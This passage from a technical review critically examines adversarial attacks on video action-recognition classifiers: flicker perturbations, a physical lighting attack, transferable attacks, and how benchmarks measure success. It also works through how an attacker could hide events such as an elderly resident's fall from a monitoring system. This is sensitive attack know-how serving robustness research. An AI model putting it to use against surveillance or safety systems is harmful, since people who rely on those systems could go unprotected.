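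|---|---|---|
| Juggling, size only | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Juggling, roughness only | 7.45% | 2.20% |
| Easier video, size only | 0.87% | 1.24% |
| Easier video, roughness only | 1.66% | 0.60% |

In both cases, the roughness penalty cut the roughness by about half but made the flicker 2.5 times as thick for the juggling video and 1.9 times as thick for the other.

Pony and colleagues judge the thicker, smoother juggling flicker to be less noticeable than the thinner one. That is plausible, since viewers might more easily mistake an average offset of 19 steps for a change in the light if it drifts slowly than one of 8 steps that jumps about. But their only evidence is their own impression and a set of videos for readers to watch. They report no test with viewers, although their abstract calls the flicker "practically unnoticeable". The small viewer test by Hwang, Kim and colleagues doesn't answer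 the question either, because it concerned a single altered frame, while this flicker lasts for the whole clip.

Roughness is also a crude measure of what people see. The 90 offsets have the same roughness at 10 frames a second as at 60, although they would look quite different. It also weights red, green and blue equally, although the eye is not equally sensitive to them.

### From one video to any video at any offset

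Each flicker in these examples was made for one video. Pony and colleagues then computed a single flicker for all the videos of a class, a single flicker for videos of all classes, and finally one that also works when it is not synchronized with the classifier's clip.

| Flicker against I3D | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One class (average of 100 classes) | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
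| All classes | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| All classes, any offset | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

Almost all of the increase in thickness occurs when the flicker has to work on a whole class instead of a single video. Going from one class to all 400 adds only about a fifth more. Videos of the same action differ in setting, lighting and camera angle, so a flicker that works on most of them can't depend much on the details of any one video. The fooling rate also varied a lot between classes, with a standard deviation of almost 12 percentage points.

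Training the flicker under random cyclic shifts, so that it would work at any offset, lowered its fooling rate by ten points and raised its thickness by another 2.5 points. The flicker also became slightly smoother, much as the C-DUP for lipstick varied less over time than the DUP. The paper doesn't give the fooling rate of the ordinary universal flicker when it is misaligned with the video, so it is unclear how much the shifts helped.

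An average offset of 15.5% is about 40 steps out of 255, and 18% is about 46. Li and colleagues allowed at most 10 steps at any pixel and still made C3D misclassify "apply lipstick" clips more than 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and datasets differ, but the gap is in the direction expected from the cancelling derivatives. A universal flicker far exceeds the perturbation limits common in this literature.

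Pony and colleagues tested the universal flicker on a large set of videos, with about 20,000 for training and 5,000 others for evaluation. Before the experiments, they removed the videos that I3D already misclassified, which is normal. They also removed "overfitted entries", a term they don't explain. If these were the videos that the network was most confident about, removing them would have raised the fooling rate.

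They repeated the attack on three smaller convolutional networks that take 16-frame clips, so a flicker has only 48 values. One universal flicker per network fooled R3D 90.3% of the time, R(2+1)D 79.0% and MC3 77.1%. Each flicker had a thickness of about 18% under a cap of 20%, so most offsets must have been at or near the limit. Their roughness was between 21% and 25.5%, well above the value for I3D.

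### How much of the success is just flicker

A change of 40 steps to the whole picture might confuse a classifier even if nobody had optimised it, so Pony and colleagues compared their universal flicker with three random ones. For the first, they drew each offset uniformly at random from the range between the lowest and highest offsets in the optimised flicker. For the second, they picked one of those two extremes at random for each offset. For the third, they shuffled the optimised values across frames and colours. The results for I3D, with different caps on the offsets, were as follows.

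| Cap on each offset | Random, even | Random, extremes | Optimised values, shuffled | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 20.3% | 34.2% | 29.3% | 78.1% |
| 20% | 32.1% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 93.0% |

At every cap, the optimised flicker fooled I3D about twice as often as the best random one. This wasn't because the random flicker was smaller. If the optimised pattern reaches the 20% cap in both directions, a random choice between its extremes has a thickness and an average roughness of 20%, both larger than the optimised flicker's. Shuffling is the most informative comparison because it keeps the same 270 values. It lowered the fooling rate from 93.0% to 42.0%, so more than half of the attack's success depends on which frame and colour each offset goes to.

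Still, 48.0% is high for random flicker, which needs no gradients or access to the model. The headline figure of 93% makes the white-box part of the attack look almost twice as effective as it was. Random flicker also needs no particular alignment, so an attacker can start it at any time. For a live stream, the fairest comparison is therefore probably between its 48.0% and the 83.1% of the offset-tolerant flicker.

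The same caution applies when a flicker computed on one network fools another. At the 20% cap, the flicker made for R(2+1)D fooled R3D 74.6% of the time, but shuffled flicker fooled R3D 57.6% of the time. The 17-point difference depends on what R3D has in common with R(2+1)D, the surrogate model.

### Flicker in real lighting

One practical advantage of a uniform offset is that an attacker can approximate it by changing the lighting, without access to the video. Pony and colleagues tried this in a room where a camera filmed someone performing an action and I3D classified the stream.

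A flicker made for a known scene and action changed the label from "ironing" to "drawing" after a delay. I3D classified the last 90 frames each time, so the wrong label appeared only as altered frames replaced clean ones in the buffer. The correct label took time to return after the attack for the same reason. At 25 frames a second, 90 frames last 3.6 seconds, so a flicker that starts with a short action may take effect too late to hide it. Cyclic training doesn't remove this delay, because it covers clips in which every frame carries part of the pattern, not clips that mix altered and clean frames.

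They also tried a universal, offset-tolerant flicker on a scene they had not prepared for. In their example, I3D labelled juggling as "skydiving". They concede that people in the room can see this version of the pattern, and suggest using it where nobody is watching or where viewers would notice the flickering without suspecting an attack. An elderly resident's carer or a security guard might well not suspect an attack, but would probably have the lighting checked.

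The demonstration consists of example videos and one plotted run, with no count of trials and failures. It shows that the attack can work in a room, but not how often. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports a 93% fooling rate for the lighting attack, but that number comes from the universal flicker against I3D, which Pony and colleagues added to the videos digitally.

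### Later tests

The same survey called this the only physical attack on action recognition in the recent literature, and no one seems to have repeated it since. *NetFlick* (2023) used flicker to attack neural video compression rather than action recognition. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, attack video-understanding models in the physical world with a printed texture instead of light, and still describe physical threats to such models as "largely underexplored".

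The digital attack has had more attention. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran it on 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly before the attack. They compared it with I-FGSM at a budget of 4/255.

| Classifier | Frames in a clip | Accuracy under flicker | Accuracy under I-FGSM |
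|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 32 | 29.3% | 0.3% |
| SlowFast | 32 | 36.1% | 2.3% |
| ir-CSN | 32 | 31.9% | 8.3% |
| X3D | 16 | 36.7% | 1.8% |

Flicker therefore fooled these classifiers between 63% and 71% of the time. This confirms that the attack works for researchers outside the group that invented it, but the rate is well below the 100% that Pony and colleagues reported for flickers made for single videos. The clips here are shorter, so a flicker for this I3D has 96 values instead of 270, and the network is a different version. Hwang and colleagues don't report the thickness of their flicker, so a stricter limit on its size could explain the gap just as well as the shorter clips.

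There is even less evidence on video transformers. Mumcu and Yilmaz included one, MViT, among the classifiers they attacked, and flicker made it mislabel videos. But they were studying how to detect attacks, so they built their test set from adversarial videos that had already fooled the model, and they don't report how often the flicker succeeded or how thick it was. There seems to be no published fooling rate for flicker on a video transformer, and the rate is hard to guess. Many transformers keep only 8 or 16 frames from several seconds of video. That would leave the attacker with 24 or 48 useful values, and a flicker that changes smoothly across the stream would jump between the frames that the model keeps.

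## Whether an attack should preserve or disrupt agreement between frames

Pony and colleagues smoothed their flicker to make it harder to see. Other researchers control how an attack changes over time to make it work on models whose weights they don't have, but they disagree about how to do it. Some push the features of neighbouring frames apart, on the theory that video models rely on consecutive frames being similar. Others try to keep the attack steady across frames. Li, Ni and Pang argue in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) that making frames less consistent sends the attack in too many directions and weakens it.

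All four attacks below compute gradients on a model whose internals the attacker can access, either a surrogate model or a public backbone (a pretrained network that other people build their systems on). The gradient calculation is therefore white-box, but most of the success rates are for attacks on other models.

### Pushing the features of neighbouring frames apart

The perturbation in *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (BTC) is universal and has 32 frames. For its nth frame, the method minimises

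Σ over k of Sim(F(x + ηₖ), F(x + δₙ)) + Σ over j of Sim(F(x + δₙ), F(x + δₙ₊ⱼ))

Here x is a still image, F gives its features in an image classifier, and Sim is cosine similarity, calculated on features in the same way as normalised correlation is on perturbations. The first sum compares the perturbed image with four copies of the clean image that carry random noise ηₖ, so minimising it moves the features away from the original. The second sum compares the perturbed image with the same image under the perturbations from the two frames before and the two frames after (j = −2, −1, 1, 2). Minimising it makes the classifier treat neighbouring frames as different pictures.

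The gradients come from ResNet-101, VGG16 or SqueezeNet, three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the perturbation budget is 16/255. The six target models were 50-layer and 101-layer versions of SlowFast, the non-local network (NL) and the Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN). The perturbation computed on ResNet-101 fooled them 79.3% of the time on Kinetics-400 and 52.0% on UCF-101. A universal version of I2V, an older attack that only moves perturbed frames away from clean ones, reached 65.9% and 30.5%. The models already misclassified more than a quarter of the Kinetics-400 videos, and the paper doesn't mention removing misclassified videos from either dataset, so the absolute figures may be too high.

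I2V lacks both the temporal sum and the noisy copies, so the gap between BTC and I2V doesn't come from the temporal sum alone. In a closer comparison with the amount of computation held fixed, using two neighbouring frames worked better than using two more noisy copies, but the paper shows this only in a graph.

Shifting BTC's perturbation by one to eight frames relative to the video hardly changed its success on 32-frame UCF-101 clips, and repeating only two of the perturbation's frames worked about as well as using all 32.

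Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, use a similar rule in their Transferable Video Attack (TVA). If zₜ stands for the features of perturbed frame t, the attack maximises

1 / (T − 1) · Σ [1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)], for t from 1 to T − 1

together with two other terms. One is the distance between clean and perturbed features. The other is a contrastive loss, which makes it hard to match a perturbed frame with its own clean version among the other frames.

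TVA computes its gradients on VideoMAE-base, a public backbone, and attacks detectors that find when actions happen in a long video, rather than clip classifiers. Three of the four detectors use the backbone unchanged, so the attacker has white-box access to a large part of each. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, TVA lowered mean average precision, a score for both the labels and their timing, from about 50% to 1.2% on the THUMOS14 dataset. For AdaTAD, the one detector with a retrained backbone, the score fell from 53.2% to 4.1%.

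### Keeping the gradients steady

In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2022), Wei, Chen and colleagues first tested whether video models rely on the same frames. They blanked one frame at a time in 400 Kinetics-400 clips and ranked the frames by how much each model's loss rose. The rankings correlated at only 0.06 to 0.13 between models with different designs, and at only 0.19 to 0.28 between the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of the same design. An attack fitted closely to the surrogate model will therefore concentrate on frames that matter less to the target model.

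Their remedy, temporal translation, replaces the gradient at each step with an average:

g = Σ wᵢ · Shift₋ᵢ(∇J(Shiftᵢ(x + δ), y)), for i from −7 to 7

For each of 15 shifts, the attack moves the perturbed clip by i frames, wrapping frames that run off one end around to the other. It computes the gradient and shifts it back into the original order. It averages these gradients using weights wᵢ that favour small shifts. If a pixel's derivative is 0.2 in the frame's original position and −0.3 when the frame is one place earlier or later, weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ give an average of −0.05. The attack then lowers the pixel instead of raising it, because the original derivative depended on the frame's exact position.

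Cyclic training for the C-DUP shifts the perturbation relative to the video. Temporal translation shifts both together, so each frame keeps its own perturbation but appears at different positions in the clip. Li, Neupane and colleagues found that position strongly affects the computed perturbation, so averaging over positions might also help an attacker who doesn't know the clip boundaries. However, Wei, Chen and colleagues tested only transfer to other models.

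Wei, Chen and colleagues used the 101-layer versions of NL, SlowFast and TPN as surrogates and limited the change to each pixel value to 16 out of 255. They tested one clip per class, each classified correctly by all six models. The average success rate on models other than the surrogate was 61.6% on Kinetics-400 and 48.6% on UCF-101. The attack transferred better when the frames stayed roughly in order. In a ten-step attack from NL, shifting the clip by a few frames gave a success rate of 43.4%, while moving frames to random positions gave 23.3%. Shifting helped much less when TPN was the surrogate, which they attribute to TPN being less sensitive to temporal patterns.

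Li, Ni and Pang compare gradients between neighbouring frames instead of between positions. Their attack, BMTC, computes the cosine similarity of the loss gradients for frames t and t + 1, averages it over the clip, and adds a tenth of that average to the loss it maximises. They argue that if the gradients of neighbouring frames point in opposite directions, the attack may oscillate instead of moving steadily towards a wrong label.

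BMTC also blends 20% of a background from another class into each frame, because models associate actions with places, such as surfing with the sea. One reward favours similar backgrounds for neighbouring frames. Another uses the outputs of three target models, so the attack doesn't rely on the surrogate alone. Success on those three models may therefore overstate how well the attack would transfer to an unknown model.

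The surrogates were again the 101-layer models, with the same budget. BMTC succeeded 66.3% of the time on UCF-101 and 75.7% on Kinetics-400, averaged over all pairs in which the surrogate and target had different designs. The corresponding averages for temporal translation were 48.8% and 62.8%. Li, Ni and Pang's own summary gives 69.3% for BMTC on UCF-101, but that is the average for the TPN surrogate alone. BMTC also fooled four video transformers on Kinetics-400 between 57.75% and 72.5% of the time, although it computed the perturbations on convolutional networks.

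### How much the temporal terms contribute

BTC has no published figure for the perturbation without its temporal sum. The temporal terms in the other three attacks have the following effects.

| Temporal term | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA's feature term, with I-FGSM | detection precision (lower is stronger) | 4.00% | 3.32% |
| TVA's feature term, with MI-FGSM | detection precision (lower is stronger) | 1.42% | 1.23% |
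| Temporal translation, with MI-FGSM | success on UCF-101 | 33.6% | 44.8% |
| Temporal translation, with MI-FGSM | success on Kinetics-400 | 40.6% | 63.5% |
| BMTC's similar backgrounds | success on UCF-101 | 61.4% | 66.3% |
| BMTC's similar gradients | success on UCF-101 | 55.5% | 66.3% |

In TVA, the term for the distance between clean and perturbed features alone lowered precision from about 50% to about 10%, and the contrastive loss accounted for most of the further drop. With MI-FGSM, the temporal term improved the result by only 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.3 that Lu and colleagues found across random seeds for the full attack. Against one detector, TriDet, adding the temporal term made the attack slightly weaker.

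The terms that steady the gradients have larger measured effects, but more agreement isn't always better. When Li, Ni and Pang raised the weight of the gradient term from 0.1 to 0.5, BMTC's average success fell to 42.8%, below the 55.5% it reached without the term. This is probably because a large weight favors perturbations that make the gradients alike, even when they do little to change the label.

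Attacks of each kind have also outperformed an attack of the other kind. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, a universal version of temporal translation reached at most 70.9% on Kinetics-400, against 79.3% for BTC. But that version was weak in some tests. When computed on TPN, it fooled TPN itself only 6.9% of the time on UCF-101, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary iterative attack, so something had gone wrong in the optimisation.

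Li, Ni and Pang compared BMTC with GCECA, an earlier attack that makes neighbouring frames less alike. BMTC scored 66.3% to GCECA's 51.5% on UCF-101, and 75.7% to 68.4% on Kinetics-400. However, GCECA used image classifiers as surrogates, while BMTC used video models and also drew on the targets' outputs. Neither comparison shows which rule is better, because the attacks differ in too many other ways.

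An attacker who has the target's own weights may not need any of these terms. On UCF-101, ordinary PGD fooled the three surrogates themselves 84% to 93% of the time, compared with 82% to 88% for BMTC and 78% to 81% for temporal translation. PGD was the strongest on each surrogate. On Kinetics-400, BMTC beat PGD on all three, but by less than five percentage points. Avoiding a close fit to one model helps an attack work on other models, but can lower its success rate on that one.

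### One perturbation that follows both rules

The two rules don't contradict each other because they apply to different things. BTC and TVA compare features, while temporal translation and BMTC work on gradients. Features and gradients are both distinct from the perturbation's pixels, and a small example shows that all three can behave differently.

Suppose a clip has two frames of one pixel each, and a network computes two features from each pixel x:

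u = max(0, 13 − x) and v = max(0, x − 13)

The clean pixels are 10 and 12, and the attacker adds 2 to both.

| | First frame | Second frame | Cosine similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pixel | 10 | 12 | |
| Clean features (u, v) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Perturbed pixel | 12 | 14 | |
| Perturbed features (u, v) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The perturbation is constant, but it pushes only the second pixel past 13, so features that agreed completely become unrelated. This raises TVA's temporal term from 0 to 1, as that attack is designed to do.

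The gradients can agree across frames even when the features disagree. Let the score of the correct class be u − v, summed over the two frames. Since u − v = 13 − x, the derivative is −1 in both frames, before and after the attack. A signed step that lowers the score therefore raises both pixels equally, which keeps the pixel pattern perfectly smooth, and the score falls from 4 to 0.

Adding the same perturbation to two frames can push their features apart only if the clean frames differ. If the pixel were 12 in both frames, for example, adding 2 to each would leave their features identical. During training, BTC adds every perturbation frame to the same still image, so a constant pattern would give a similarity of 1, the worst possible value for its temporal sum. This forces the perturbation to change over time. TVA compares frames of an actual video, so it can push their features apart with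 a constant pattern if the video has some movement.

Steady gradients don't guarantee a steady perturbation either. Wei, Chen and colleagues say that temporal translation produces perturbations that are inconsistent over time, and suggest that a defender could look for this inconsistency. BMTC is more likely to produce similar patterns on neighbouring frames, because frames with similar gradients get similar signed steps. However, Li, Ni and Pang don't measure how similar the patterns are.

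### When software blends the frames

How a perturbation changes from frame to frame matters when software processes the video before the model receives it. Huang, Hong and colleagues studied this in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (July 2026), though on video generators, not classifiers. They perturb videos of a person to stop others from using the footage to generate new videos of that person. An opponent then tries to remove the protection by averaging neighbouring frames or interpolating new ones. They report that this greatly weakens perturbations that are inconsistent over time, while a perturbation trained to be consistent keeps its effect.

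Arithmetic explains the result for averaging. Suppose software replaces each frame with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. A repeating perturbation of (2, 2, 2, 2) stays unchanged, whereas (2, −2, 2, −2) becomes about (−0.67, 0.67, −0.67, 0.67), losing two thirds of its size and changing sign. Averaging changes the pixels in this way regardless of which model receives them, so it could also weaken a BTC perturbation before it reaches a classifier. The effect on the attack's success rate is harder to predict, because averaging also blurs the video.

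Huang and colleagues also found something like the boundary effect. A perturbation computed for one 25-frame video lost most of its effect when they cut the video to its last nine frames, so they train a single perturbation on short windows taken from different places in several videos of the same person. Perturbations computed separately for each frame ruined a single image, but in a video the picture gradually recovered in later frames because the generators' encoder compresses several frames together. This weakness may not carry over from generators to video classifiers, since BTC also computes its perturbation with image models and still works on video classifiers.

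An attack that pushes features apart isn't necessarily easy to remove by averaging frames. Lu and colleagues report that TVA remained stronger than the attacks they compared it with after the frames were jittered, dropped, smoothed or resampled. Since TVA's temporal term contributes so little, its other two terms may be responsible for this robustness.

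## How attack success is measured

Researchers calculate attack success in several ways, and the choice can change a result by more than the gap between two attacks.

### Which videos count

Clean accuracy is the share of test videos that a classifier labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. The attack success rate covers only the videos that the classifier labels correctly when clean. It is the share of those that the attack turns into errors. If A is clean accuracy and S is the success rate, then

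robust accuracy = A × (1 − S)

as long as the attack never turns a wrong label into the right one.

Plinskiy and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes a correct label to a wrong one. In their benchmark, a transformer called UniFormerV2 has a clean accuracy of 86.73%, and attacks on it succeed 68.89% of the time. Out of 10,000 videos, it would label 8,673 correctly without an attack, and the attack would make 5,975 of those labels wrong. The remaining 2,698 correct labels give a robust accuracy of 26.98%. Including the 1,327 videos that the model mislabels without an attack would give a success rate of 73.02%, about four points too high.

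This error is larger for weaker classifiers. The convolutional network R(2+1)D labels only 46.96% of clean videos correctly in the same benchmark. Attacks on it succeed 76.92% of the time, but 89.16% of its labels under attack are wrong.

Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank classifiers differently. Attacks succeed less often on TPN (59.63%) than on UniFormerV2, yet TPN's robust accuracy is slightly lower (25.48%) because it makes more mistakes on clean videos. Robust accuracy is probably more important when choosing a classifier for a camera, while success rate is more useful for judging the attack.

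Older studies often report a fooling rate or fooling ratio. Wei and colleagues' definition does not specify whether to count videos that the network misclassified before the attack. Pony and colleagues removed those videos beforehand, so their fooling ratio is an attack success rate as defined above.

Li and colleagues report two attack success rates: the share of target-class clips that C3D misclassifies and the share of clips from other classes that it classifies correctly. When the target class is "apply lipstick", the second rate is 91.8% even without a perturbation, so both rates need to be compared with a baseline on clean clips.

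| Target class | Misread when clean | Misread under C-DUP | Success on clips read correctly when clean | Other classes correct, clean | Other classes correct, C-DUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply lipstick | 4.5% | 84% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 87.52% |
| Sliding hand right | 12.9% | 85.14% | 82.9% | 90.4% | 81.03% |
| Shaking hand | 6.3% | 79.03% | 77.6% | 89.9% | 57.78% (?) |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that clips misclassified when clean stay misclassified under attack. If the perturbation corrects some of them, the true values are slightly higher. The attack on "sliding hand right" looks slightly stronger than the one on lipstick, but not after the baseline is removed. Removing the baseline matters more for weaker attacks. For example, it lowers the DUP's average on "sliding hand right" from 52.42% to 45.4%.

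The clean baseline for UCF-101 is uncertain. Li and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 96.1% for C3D in the 2018 version of their study and 91.8% in the 2019 version, although the attack results are identical. The lipstick C-DUP therefore lowers accuracy on the other classes by almost nine points from the 2018 baseline, or about four from the 2019 baseline.

### Budgets on one scale

A success rate means little without the limit on the perturbation, and researchers state that limit in different units. The I3D classifier used by Pony and colleagues takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so a limit of 0.2 on that scale is 10% of the range, not 20%.

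| Limit on each pixel value | Steps out of 255 | Share of the pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| Plinskiy and colleagues | 8 | 3.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 3.9% |
| Pony and colleagues, lowest cap | about 13 | 5% |
| BTC and temporal translation | 16 | 6.3% |
| Pony and colleagues, highest cap | 51 | 20% |

The universal flicker's 93% fooling rate is in the last row. At the 5% cap, which is still looser than the limits in Li and Plinskiy, the rate was 26.2%.

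*RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, treats success as a curve that rises with the attacker's distortion budget, so a result at one budget is a single point on the curve. Pony and colleagues tested flicker at four budgets, which gives a rough curve. Plinskiy and colleagues used one budget in their benchmark, and they acknowledge that larger budgets or longer attacks could change the ranking of the methods.

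For attacks without a fixed limit, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting the distortion instead of the success rate. An unlimited attack can keep increasing the perturbation until it works, so a 100% success rate is not very informative. For example, flickers made for single videos on I3D always succeeded, so the useful figure is their average thickness of 1.0%. On R(2+1)D, single-video flickers had an average thickness of 2.4% and succeeded 93.0% of the time.

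### What image-quality metrics miss

A pixel limit does not describe how visible a perturbation is, so researchers also compare the altered video with the clean one. The simplest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Adding 4 to every pixel in every frame gives an MSE of 16 and a PSNR of 36.1 decibels. Adding 4 to one frame and subtracting 4 from the next gives exactly the same result, although the second video flickers.

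SSIM is even less suited to whole-frame flicker. A uniform offset leaves its contrast and structure terms unchanged and lowers its brightness term only mildly. On a patch with an average brightness of 128, adding 51 lowers SSIM only to 0.95, and subtracting 51 lowers it to 0.88. A flicker that alternates between these extremes would average about 0.91, almost the same as the average for attacks on the model ILA in the benchmark (0.9123), even though the flicker's PSNR would be only 14 decibels.

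LPIPS compares the features that a trained image network extracts from the two versions of a frame, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means the two versions are more similar. LPIPS usually matches human judgement better than PSNR does for blur, texture and small shifts but, like PSNR, it compares one frame at a time.

VMAF, developed at Netflix to rate compressed video, combines several measures of lost detail into a score from 0 to 100, using a model trained on viewers' ratings. It also includes a motion term, but the standard version measures motion only in the clean video, so flicker added by an attacker doesn't change that term.

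Averaging PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS over frames ignores the order of the frames. On a motionless scene, the per-frame brightness offsets (2, 2, −2, −2) and (2, −2, 2, −2) get the same scores on all three metrics, although brightness reverses twice as often in the second pattern. Detecting the difference requires a measure that compares neighbouring frames, such as roughness or a motion-consistency measure. The benchmark of Plinskiy and colleagues records PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and VMAF but no measure of flicker, so its quality scores cannot show whether an attack would be noticeable in motion.

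### A common test for many classifiers

Plinskiy and colleagues built VCR-Bench because differences in clip length, frame sampling, preprocessing and budget made published results hard to compare. They say video classification lacks robustness benchmarks, which is true for attacks, but *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* had already tested video models on natural image corruptions. It found that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks and robustness increased with model capacity and computation.

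VCR-Bench includes 30 classifiers and 14 attacks. The main experiments use 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos. White-box attacks get 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Query-based attacks, which work without gradients, get 200 steps. The software cuts each video into clips in a fixed way, runs the classifier on them, and combines the results into one label per video.

The published table covers 19 of the 30 models and averages each model's results over all the attacks run on it. C3D and I3D are not among the 19, so the table cannot be compared directly with the live-stream and flicker studies. These are some of the results:

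| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Robust accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% | 18.86 |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% | 14.72 |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% | 16.22 |
| Video Swin | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% | 13.52 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% | 12.69 |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% | 12.53 |
| ActionCLIP | 66.91% | 72.38% | 18.48% | 20.00 |
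| AMD | 77.75% | 72.55% | 21.34% | 10.96 |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% | 15.66 |

High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate. Plinskiy and colleagues also suggest that robustness depends more on how a model combines evidence over time than on whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network, and that structured temporal mechanisms appear to help. The table supports this only weakly. TSN, which only averages scores from frames spread across the video, has the third-lowest attack success rate. TSM's rate rises from 54.91% to 64.22% with the addition of non-local layers, which let distant frames influence one another. The models also differ in training data and size, so the table can't isolate the effect of how they combine frames.

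The caption describes the attacks as targeted but does not specify whether success requires the chosen wrong label. Any wrong label seems to count, because in all 19 rows robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times the share of attacks that failed, apart from rounding. If success required the chosen label, a video given a different wrong label would count as neither a success nor correct, and the figures would no longer match.

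### Averages over strong and weak attacks

An average success rate between 60% and 70% suggests that a typical attack works about two times in three. The results for individual attacks, averaged over the models and without any defence, are quite different:

| Attack | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 93.0% | 5.2% |
| Perceptual attack, LPIPS version | 93.0% | 3.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 89.5% | 7.8% |
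| AMI-FGSM | 89.2% | 8.0% |
| Korhonen | 87.5% | 9.2% |
| Perceptual attack, DISTS version | 12.6% | 65.0% |
| StAdv, which warps the frames | 9.6% | 67.0% |

Five of the seven attacks succeed about 90% of the time and the other two about 11%, so their mean of 67.8% isn't close to the rate of any single attack. Leaving out StAdv alone would raise the mean to 77.5%. Plinskiy and colleagues note that some combinations of model and attack may not be compatible. If a weak attack didn't run on one model, that model would look much more vulnerable for this reason alone. Three of the seven attacks are versions of FGSM, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Including all three in the average also gives that type of attack more weight.

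An attacker with full access can try every attack on a video and keep whichever works. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) calls this attack bundling and shows that separate error rates can be misleading. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on video A only and another on video B only. Each succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who uses both succeeds every time. *RobustART* (2021) therefore counts a classifier as robust on an example only if it withstands all the attacks, in preference to simple averaging.

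In this worst case, average robust accuracy cannot exceed the table's 3.8% for the LPIPS version of the perceptual attack, because a video that survives all seven attacks must survive that one. The mean robust accuracy in the model table is about 25%. An individual model such as TAdaFormer could still do much better than 3.8%, and the results by attack on the benchmark's website would help to check this. The online leaderboard may also have newer results than the paper.

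TAdaFormer's lead may also depend on the limit of 20 steps. If attacks stop when they succeed and otherwise use all 20 steps, the averages imply that successful attacks took about 7.5 steps on AMD but almost 18 on TAdaFormer. Many attacks on TAdaFormer would then have succeeded just before the limit, so more steps would probably have raised the attack success rate. This calculation is rough, because attacks on ActionCLIP averaged exactly 20 steps despite succeeding 72% of the time, which suggests that early stopping was off for some runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a direct test of doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate increases.

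Early stopping also complicates the quality scores, because a failed attack keeps changing the video until the last step. If the average includes failures, a model that resists more attacks will show more distortion even if the successful perturbations are no larger. Attacks on TAdaFormer caused the most distortion, and Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that fooling it takes a more visible perturbation, but failed attacks could also explain the result.

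The sample is small as well. A model with 75% clean accuracy leaves about 75 usable videos. For one attack with a success rate of 65%, the standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 75) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. Averaging over attacks reduces this only partly, because they all use the same videos. The gap of 27 points between TAdaFormer and R(2+1)D is too large to be explained by the choice of videos alone. But nine of the 19 models lie between 66.0% and 69.2%, and their order means very little.

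Each model's success rate also covers only the videos that model classified correctly, so the set of videos differs between models. R(2+1)D's set is about half the size of UniFormerV2's and probably contains easier videos. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of flicker by using only videos that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly.

### From clips to whole events

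The benchmark fixes how the software samples frames, and the attacker computes each perturbation for exactly those frames. This makes experiments repeatable, but it also means the attacker knows where each clip starts and ends, which is unknown on a live stream. A high benchmark score therefore does not measure whether a perturbation still works when clips start at different frames.

Even a test with random boundaries would usually report success per clip. An elderly resident's fall may span several clips, and the attacker has to keep the system from recognising the whole event. Suppose C3D misreads 84% of clips, as it did on average under the C-DUP for lipstick, and an event spans five clips. If the errors are independent and the system raises an alarm whenever it recognises a single clip, the attacker hides the event with probability

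0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42

To hide 84% of such events, the attacker would need to fool the classifier on about 97% of clips.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because clips of one event show the same person, room and lighting. Suppose 80% of events are easy to hide, with a 95% success rate per clip, and the rest are hard, with a rate of 40%. The average per clip is still 84%, but the attacker now hides 62% of events. If the classifier always misread either all five clips of an event or none, the attacker would hide 84%. Overlap between clips also makes errors more alike. In Pony and colleagues' lighting experiment, I3D made two predictions a second, so consecutive 90-frame inputs shared about 86% of their frames.

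The result depends just as much on how the system combines clips. If it must recognise the event in at least three of the five clips before raising an alarm, the attacker only has to fool it on three. This rule can discard a single correct label as easily as a single wrong one. If the attack succeeds on each clip independently 84% of the time, it hides 97% of events from this system, compared with 42% from a system that raises an alarm after recognising the event in any one clip.

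Systems that smooth scores instead of counting labels behave differently again. Suppose three consecutive clips of a fall get these scores under attack:

| Clip | Fall | Sit | Bend | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
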